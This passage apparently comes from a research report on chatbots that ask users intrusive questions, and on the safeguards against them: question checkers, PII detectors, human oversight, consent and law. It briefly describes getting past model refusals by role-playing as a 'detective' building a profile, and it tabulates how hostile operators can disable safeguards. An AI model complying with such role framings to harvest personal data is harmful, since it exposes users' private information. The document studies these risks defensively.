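A checker reads a proposed question along with the conversation, then allows it, blocks it or sends it back for rewriting. Jackson and Williams's robot similarly checked the possible meanings of an order before asking about them. A checker for the film chatbot could replace "Do you live alone?" with "Will anyone be watching with you?"

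Some interview chatbots already use automatic checks. In one built by Li and colleagues, a language model checks that each message is on topic and contains exactly one question, and can have the message regenerated if it fails. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a system that checks whether the person has refused to answer before it asks a follow-up, and moves on if they have. Neither system checks whether a question is intrusive.

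Research on model judges has focused on whether questions are useful. In *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote clarifying questions for ambiguous web searches, scored them for relevance and for how much they would clarify, and kept the best ten for each search. Three copies of GPT-4o, prompted to act as a strict, a typical and a lenient judge, then rated questions on seven qualities, which included clarity and usefulness but not bias or intrusiveness.

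The researchers also hired workers to rank 1,000 questions from five sources, four AI systems and one human. The workers and the model judges agreed on the best source and on the worst, which was the human one. This is encouraging, but agreement about whole sources doesn't show that a checker would judge single questions correctly, as it would need to.

The judges may also favour questions that ask for too much. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings for usefulness (0.90) but barely with those for complexity (0.08), which included whether a question introduced needless technical terms or assumptions. In a second test, about whether people met the conditions of various rules, 99% of the human-written questions called for a yes or no, compared with 12% of GPT-5.1's. The judges rated GPT-5.1's questions 9.15 out of 10 for usefulness and the human-written ones 6.92, though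 the researchers didn't compare these ratings with people's. Answering "Are you over 65?" reveals less than answering "How old are you?", so a checker that relied on such ratings could pick the more intrusive question.

Model judges do well when a privacy question has a clear answer. In *MuPPET* (2026), a judge and a person agreed in 94% to 96% of cases on whether a reply had leaked private information. Judging sensitivity seems harder. The larger models in Meisenbacher and colleagues' study came close to the average human rating, but models generally rated texts as more private than people did. People mostly chose 1 or 2, while models more often chose 3 or 4. A checker with the same tendency would block too many questions. That study tested texts rather than questions, but Borah and colleagues' judge also disagreed with people mainly over sensitive, leading or confusing questions.

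A checker also has to consider what the user has already disclosed, since answers that are harmless separately can identify someone together.

### Why a good checker can be mostly wrong when it blocks

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot proposes a million questions, of which 1% are intrusive. A checker catches 95% of the intrusive ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would be right about 98% of the time, but it would still let through 500 intrusive questions and block 19,800 others, so accuracy alone is a poor guide.

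| | Blocked | Shown to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive questions | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable questions | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Users see 500 intrusive questions instead of 10,000, but about two thirds of the blocked questions were acceptable. That share is high because there are 99 acceptable questions for every intrusive one. If 10% of the questions were intrusive, the checker would correctly block 95,000 and wrongly block 18,000.

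Detectors of personal information face the same problem. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports phone numbers in 0.41% of WildChat conversations, or 4,100 in a million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other conversations would raise about 4,980 false alarms, more than the 4,100 conversations that contain a phone number.

The harm from a wrong block depends on what the chatbot does next. The film chatbot can ask about company for the evening instead, with little lost, but if the hospital's chatbot drops its question, a patient may go home with nobody to help them. Wrong blocks would probably also cluster on topics that look sensitive. If 50,000 of the acceptable questions were about health and the checker blocked 20% of those, health questions would account for 10,000 of the 19,800 mistakes, while the overall error rate would still be 2%.

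One remedy is to have a second checker review only the 29,300 blocked questions. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's, wrongly blocked questions would fall to 396, while intrusive questions shown to users would rise from 500 to 975. But real models probably share many mistakes. Agreement among the three OpenAI models that Meisenbacher and colleagues tested was 0.98, so a second checker from the same family might add little.

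### Warning users before they send private details

A detector can also read the user's reply and warn them before they send it. Zhan and colleagues compared two detectors when they needed to count the personal details in their trial. One researcher coded 60 conversations by hand, and they measured how well each tool agreed with that coding, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

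The correction for chance matters because most messages contain nothing personal. If 90 out of 100 messages contain no personal details, a tool that never flags anything agrees with the human coder on 90 of them. But chance agreement is also 90%, so the tool's kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

NuExtract, a language model that specialises in extracting information, scored a kappa of 0.818. Microsoft Presidio, an older tool, scored only 0.32, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The gap is large, although kappa doesn't distinguish missed details from false alarms, and another human coder might have made different choices.

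*REDACT* (2026) compares newer detectors. The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of flagged items that are personal details, with recall, the share of personal details the tool finds.

| Detector | F1 score | Recall for the most sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% |
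| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |

Presidio found only 23% of the least sensitive details. It can also flag details wrongly. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a test in which only 51% of the items Presidio flagged as birth dates were correct, because it flags dates of every kind.

The best detectors in the table are large models that normally run on a company's servers, so screening a message with one means sending the message to that company. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is small enough to run on the user's own computer. Developers can also use it to clean training data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data (2)* (2026). OpenAI reports an F1 score of 96% for Privacy Filter on a standard test, far above its score in *REDACT*, so a detector's score on one set of texts may not predict its score on another.

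Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of information: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for health, religion or sexuality. If a woman answers "Do you live alone?" with "Yes, since my husband died in March," it might flag the month but not that her husband died or that she lives alone.

Warnings seem to make people more careful. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents with a copy of ChatGPT. In one session, a panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing details such as a name or address. The panel let the student remove each detail, make it more general or replace it with a fake one. Students concentrated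 on the task and paid little attention to privacy without the panel, but took more steps to protect the information when they had it, including some by hand.

Every student used the version without the panel first, so practice may explain some of the change. The private details also came from the researchers' documents, and people may behave differently when a chatbot asks about their own lives. The researchers made the panel ignore health and financial details to see whether students would protect them unprompted, but a real tool with the same gap could falsely reassure users.

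People who disclose the most may also benefit less from this kind of tool. In Li and colleagues' interviews, the quarter of participants who had disclosed the most removed on average only 36% of their personal details after the tool highlighted them, compared with 62% for the quarter who had disclosed the least. Those who had disclosed the most still had roughly eight or nine details each in their transcripts. Participants edited their transcripts after the interview, when the chatbot already had their answers, so the tool protects people only if the operator discards the original.

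### When the operator wants the information

Most of these safeguards depend on the operator's cooperation. An operator who is trying to collect personal information can bypass or remove nearly all of them.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | What a hostile operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset filtering | The model's developer | Request intrusive questions in the system prompt |
| Preference training | The model's developer | Write a prompt that gets past the model's refusals |
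| System prompt | The operator | Replace the instruction with its opposite |
| Question checker | Usually the operator | Switch it off, or use it to pick the most revealing question |
| Warning tool | The user, if it runs on their device | Ask for details that the tool doesn't recognise |

Zhan and colleagues got past their models' refusals by giving them a role such as "detective" and describing the task as building a profile. A checker run by the company that hosts the chatbot would be harder to evade, because the operator couldn't switch it off. But it might have to rely on the operator's description of the chatbot's purpose. If an operator claimed to run a hospital service, "Do you live alone?" would look reasonable.

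Zhan and colleagues recommend detectors that consider context, but warn that a sympathetic chatbot can make disclosure seem appropriate. One participant told such a chatbot about a mother who opposed the marriage. A warning tool on the user's own computer would be outside the operator's control, but it would find no name, address or account number to flag in that disclosure.

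## What can human oversight, consent and law add?

Some operators have a good reason to want personal information. An oral historian, for example, needs names, dates and places. In April 2026, De Lima and Yang published *YIELD*, a collection of conversations for training what they call information elicitation agents, which question people to serve an institution's purposes instead of the user's. The collection contains oral histories, US Supreme Court proceedings, 148 academic interviews and 129 journalistic interviews.

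They used a reward to decide which of the recorded questions a model should imitate most. It scores a question by the reply it received:

R = |E(reply) \ E(before)|

E(reply) is the set of people, places, organisations, dates and similar items named in the reply, and E(before) is the set that either speaker had already mentioned. R is the number of items in E(reply) that are not in E(before). A question scores 3 if the person replies, "I moved to Leeds in 1998 with my sister Anna." The reply "I was lonely and drinking too much" is more private but scores 0. A question's total also includes the scores of later replies, discounted by 10% per step. If the reply after the one about Leeds adds two new names, the first question's total is 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8.

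Names, places and dates also identify people, so this reward works against data minimisation. That matters little when an astronaut is telling NASA's historians about a mission, but a company could use the same reward to train a chatbot that questions its customers.

The experiments don't show that the reward makes a model more intrusive. The models only wrote the next question for recorded conversations, and nobody answered those questions. Workers rated how well each question probed for deeper information. They gave the model trained with the reward 3.45 out of 5, the real interviewers 3.71, and a model given only a written prompt 4.17. De Lima and Yang describe the prompted model's questions as more leading than real ones, but they didn't measure leading wording.

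De Lima and Yang propose several safeguards but did not test them. Developers could restrict an agent's questions through its prompt or a filter, and test the agent for biased questioning. Operators could collect only necessary data, store it securely and get clear consent. In sensitive settings, an institution such as a research ethics board would approve the system, and people would monitor and audit it.

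### People who check the questions

Questions are easiest to check before anyone has to answer them. One reviewer can read a list of 20 questions and spare a million users a leading question or a missing answer option. Advance review suits narrow tasks, such as taking a witness's first account, as Dando and Adam's chatbot did. But most assistants write their questions during the conversation, so a reviewer can approve only their instructions and a sample of their questions.

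*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of preparation with live supervision. Google's system AMIE questioned 100 patients of a Boston clinic by text chat, up to five days before an urgent appointment. The researchers first adjusted its prompts using feedback from clinical experts and conversations with simulated patients. After a pilot with ten real patients, they paused recruitment to review the data, including the transcripts, and made no changes to the protocol.

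A doctor watched every conversation over a video call, with instructions to interrupt if someone was in danger, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if it could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The doctors never had to stop a conversation. In three cases, the doctor spoke to the patient: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

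This is encouraging, but with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 in a million. The criteria also didn't cover privacy, so a needless personal question would have counted only if it upset the patient or made them want to stop. The study excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or had booked an appointment about their mental health, two subjects where questions can easily be intrusive. One patient raised each subject anyway, because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their appointment.

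Live supervision is also hard to scale, because a doctor who has to watch each conversation could almost as easily ask the questions. Brodeur and colleagues describe a looser arrangement at the company Alan Health, where a doctor must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. By then, the patient may already have answered an intrusive question.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes an AI system that takes the patient's history but gives no individual medical advice until a doctor has reviewed the case. Because the review comes after the interview, it can catch a wrong diagnosis but can't stop a bad question before the patient answers it. Busy reviewers may also skip the review. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the clinicians who went on to see the patients reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to read the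 transcript or its summary.

Auditors can read a sample of past conversations and compare the questions that different groups received, which no single user can do. Finding rare problems requires large samples, though. If one conversation in a thousand contains an intrusive question, a random sample of 100 will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Auditors would need to read about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

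Complaints can come from any conversation and are easy to collect, but users have to notice that something is wrong. In Zhan and colleagues' trial, people often expressed discomfort to the chatbots that asked openly for personal information, but never to the sympathetic ones. An operator who relied on complaints would therefore hear about the open requests but miss the sympathetic chatbots. Children are even less likely to complain, and a consumer group's testers, rather than users, exposed the talking bear Kumma.

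### Reviewers who see private answers

Checking whether a chatbot asks for too much usually requires reading what people told it. In the Boston study, a hospital employee removed identifying details from every transcript by hand, and a researcher checked the result before Google received it. This kept patients' identities from Google, but it meant more people at the hospital saw their conversations.

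Reviewers at other companies have seen far more. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. The workers said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Some users had sent explicit photos. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that two of the workers had seen selfies.

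Meta replied that it limits what contractors see and has rules for handling personal information, but that workers on personalisation projects may see some of it. These contractors were helping to improve the chatbot, but a privacy auditor would need much the same access, and users would be just as exposed if the auditor misused it.

One partial solution is to show reviewers the chatbot's questions and hide the user's replies. A reviewer could recognise "What's your home address?" as a needless question from a film chatbot without seeing the address. But questions often repeat what the user has said, as in "How long have you had HIV?" Reviewers may also need the hidden replies to judge whether a question was relevant.

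### What people can consent to

People usually agree to a privacy policy before they know what a chatbot will ask. The patients in Boston gave more informed consent than most users do, because they signed a form and knew that a doctor was watching. Even so, they were most often neutral on two points, one of which was whether AMIE would keep their information confidential, and some of those interviewed afterwards worried about data privacy.

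Users may also misunderstand who receives their answers. *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (2025) describes interviews with 23 people who use or build the chatbots in OpenAI's store. Some users wrongly believed that a chatbot's creator could read their conversations. But a creator can connect a chatbot to an outside service, which then receives some of what the user enters, and few people could work this out during an ordinary conversation.

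Understanding how their data will be used doesn't help people much if they have no choice about it. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would start using people's conversations with its chatbot to target advertisements, and that the only way to opt out was to stop using the chatbot. The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that the obvious next worry was a chatbot that nudges people to disclose details useful for targeting.

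A chatbot could ask for consent each time it asks a sensitive question. A hospital's chatbot might write, "Do you live alone? I'm asking so that we can arrange help after your operation. You can skip this question." The patient can then judge whether the reason makes sense. It would be hard to find a good reason for a film chatbot to ask the same question. But a dishonest operator can invent a reason as easily as Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbots promised confidentiality.

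The experiments described so far give only indirect evidence on whether a "skip" option changes what people disclose. In Guven and colleagues' study, only students with the AI interviewer, which had a skip button, skipped questions. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but it could come from the button or from talking to a machine. In Zhan and colleagues' study, people disclosed much less to a form they could decline with a single button than to the most successful chatbots, but the form also differed from the chatbots in many other ways. A cleaner test would give everyone the same chatbot, with or without a skip button, and vary whether the chatbot gives a true reason, a false one or none.

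A skip option also means little if refusing costs the user other help, as it did with ChatGPT in Surfshark's tax example.

### What the law covers

A law can restrict what an AI system asks, or only what happens to the answer. The table shows the main rules in the European Union and the United States as of December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect on the question | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
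| US children's privacy rule (COPPA) | Already in force | Treats a request for a child's personal information as collection | Limits use and storage |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Already in force | Indirect, since the operator may not collect unneeded answers | Limits use and storage |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation, which could include questions | None specifically |
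| EU AI Act, human oversight | December 2027 for uses such as hiring | Requires that people can intervene | None specifically |
| New York's law on chatbots and minors | January 2027 | Bans some kinds of output, including flattery | Requires deletion of age data after checks |
| California's Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Requires a risk assessment that covers privacy | Turns off lasting memory by default for children |

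COPPA, the US children's online privacy rule, comes closest to regulating the question itself. The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (eCFR, 2013) defines collection to include "requesting, prompting, or encouraging a child to submit personal information online". On its face, this covers a question that asks for personal information, even if the child doesn't answer. The rule protects children under 13 who use services directed at children, or services whose operators know they are collecting a child's information.

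With some exceptions, the operator must first get a parent's verifiable consent, for example through a signed form or a video call. It must also tell the parent what information it intends to collect, which is easy for a form with two fields but hard for a chatbot that generates its questions during the conversation. The rule also bars an operator from requiring a child to disclose more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or other activity. An operator therefore couldn't require a child to give her full name to play with an AI toy if the game didn't need it.

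The rule has gaps. A child's name or home address is personal information, but her answer to "What makes you sad?" counts only if the operator combines it with an identifier, such as her name or a code that tracks her device. A recording of her voice also counts, but the operator needs no parental consent if it collects nothing else, uses the recording only to respond to her request and deletes it immediately. Because the rule is about privacy, it doesn't ban a question for being sexual, as Kumma's was.

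**Data minimisation in Europe.** The GDPR has no list of forbidden questions, but it can rule out a question by requiring that data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The French railway company SNCF Connect required online customers to choose "Mr" or "Ms". The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021, and Mousse appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) summarises the ruling that followed. The company wanted the title to personalise its messages, but the court found that doing so wasn't indispensable for selling a ticket, since a neutral greeting would work just as well.

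The court looked at what the customer was buying and whether a less intrusive option would do, so a chatbot's operator can't justify a question just by naming a purpose that the answer serves. A restaurant's chatbot that requires a diner's date of birth to send birthday offers would probably fail that test. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a question the diner can ignore, because SNCF Connect's customers had to answer.

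The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. An operator may not process them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. Answers that reveal such information indirectly can also be protected. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that naming someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. If a chatbot asks a woman about her husband and she replies that she has a wife, the operator may therefore have collected specially protected data without meaning to.

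The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. In July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process and that disagreement about its content had delayed a vote.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that befriends people to get their savings details for a fraud would probably break this rule. A sympathetic chatbot that collects ages and hobbies might not, because the harm from each answer is small or hard to prove.

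The Act also requires that people can understand, override and stop certain high-risk systems. These include systems that evaluate job applicants, so an AI interviewer could fall under the rule, but a chatbot that plans dinners would not. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes a July 2026 amendment that postponed this group of duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they apply from August 2028. Even then, the duty to make oversight possible doesn't guarantee that someone will read each question before an applicant sees it.

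About a dozen US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). These laws mostly deal with suicide, sexual content and emotional dependence, but some touch on questions. New York's earlier law defines an AI companion partly by its unsolicited questions about emotions, according to the Business Council of New York State, a lobby group, in its memo on a newer bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Asking "How are you feeling?" unprompted can therefore help bring a chatbot under the earlier law, but the definition doesn't forbid the question.

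The newer New York law covers 12 categories of unsafe features for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists flattery and emotional appeals by the chatbot among the banned outputs. This could rule out some techniques that make people willing to disclose more, such as "You're so thoughtful. What else worries you about your parents?" Washington's law, which takes effect on the same day, bars companion chatbots from asking minors for gifts or purchases to keep a relationship going, according to the privacy association IAPP. This rule does not stop them from asking minors for secrets.

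California's newest law requires operators who let children use companion chatbots to assess the risk of privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to undergo independent audits (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). An assessor could test whether the chatbot asks children for their addresses or questions some groups more than others, but the value of these assessments will depend on how thorough they are.

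Adam's Law also shows how a child-protection rule can require personal information. Operators must determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. On a phone, an app will usually receive the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. On the web, the chatbot can't just ask users their age, because California's proposed regulations reject self-declared ages. The regulations allow facial analysis and government identification, which reveal more than a stated age would. They also allow cryptographic methods, which would protect privacy better because they confirm only whether someone is a minor.

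Most of these companion laws would not cover an ordinary shopping assistant. California's definition covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes customer-service bots. A shop's chatbot that asks for a niece's full name and birthday would instead fall under general privacy law.

### The rules of chatbot stores

A company that hosts other people's chatbots can set its own rules and remove chatbots that break them. OpenAI, for example, explicitly forbids the outside tools used by chatbots in its store from collecting passwords, but some have collected them anyway.

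*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo et al., 2026) audited 5,286 of the store's chatbots and examined 44,102 parameters, the slots for information in a chatbot's requests to outside services. About 35% of these could carry sensitive or identifying information, and only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed what the chatbots could send. Parameters can also lead a chatbot to ask questions. For example, if a booking service requires an email address, the chatbot will normally ask for one.

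Many of those questions will be legitimate, since a booking service may well need the address. The audit examined what the chatbots could send. It did not cover what they asked in conversation or how long the recipients kept the answers, so it is better evidence of poor disclosure than of needless questions.

Other rules in the store also seem poorly enforced. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) describes an automated test of 782 of the store's chatbots, in which 58.7% gave at least one response that broke OpenAI's policies. The test didn't cover the rules on collecting data, and its prompts deliberately tried to provoke violations, so ordinary users would see fewer.

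A store could do more than an outside auditor because it can read the system prompts. It could search them for instructions to collect names or build profiles, and test suspicious chatbots with simulated users before publishing them. A dishonest operator could still avoid the store by downloading an open model, as Zhan and colleagues did, and putting the chatbot on its own website.
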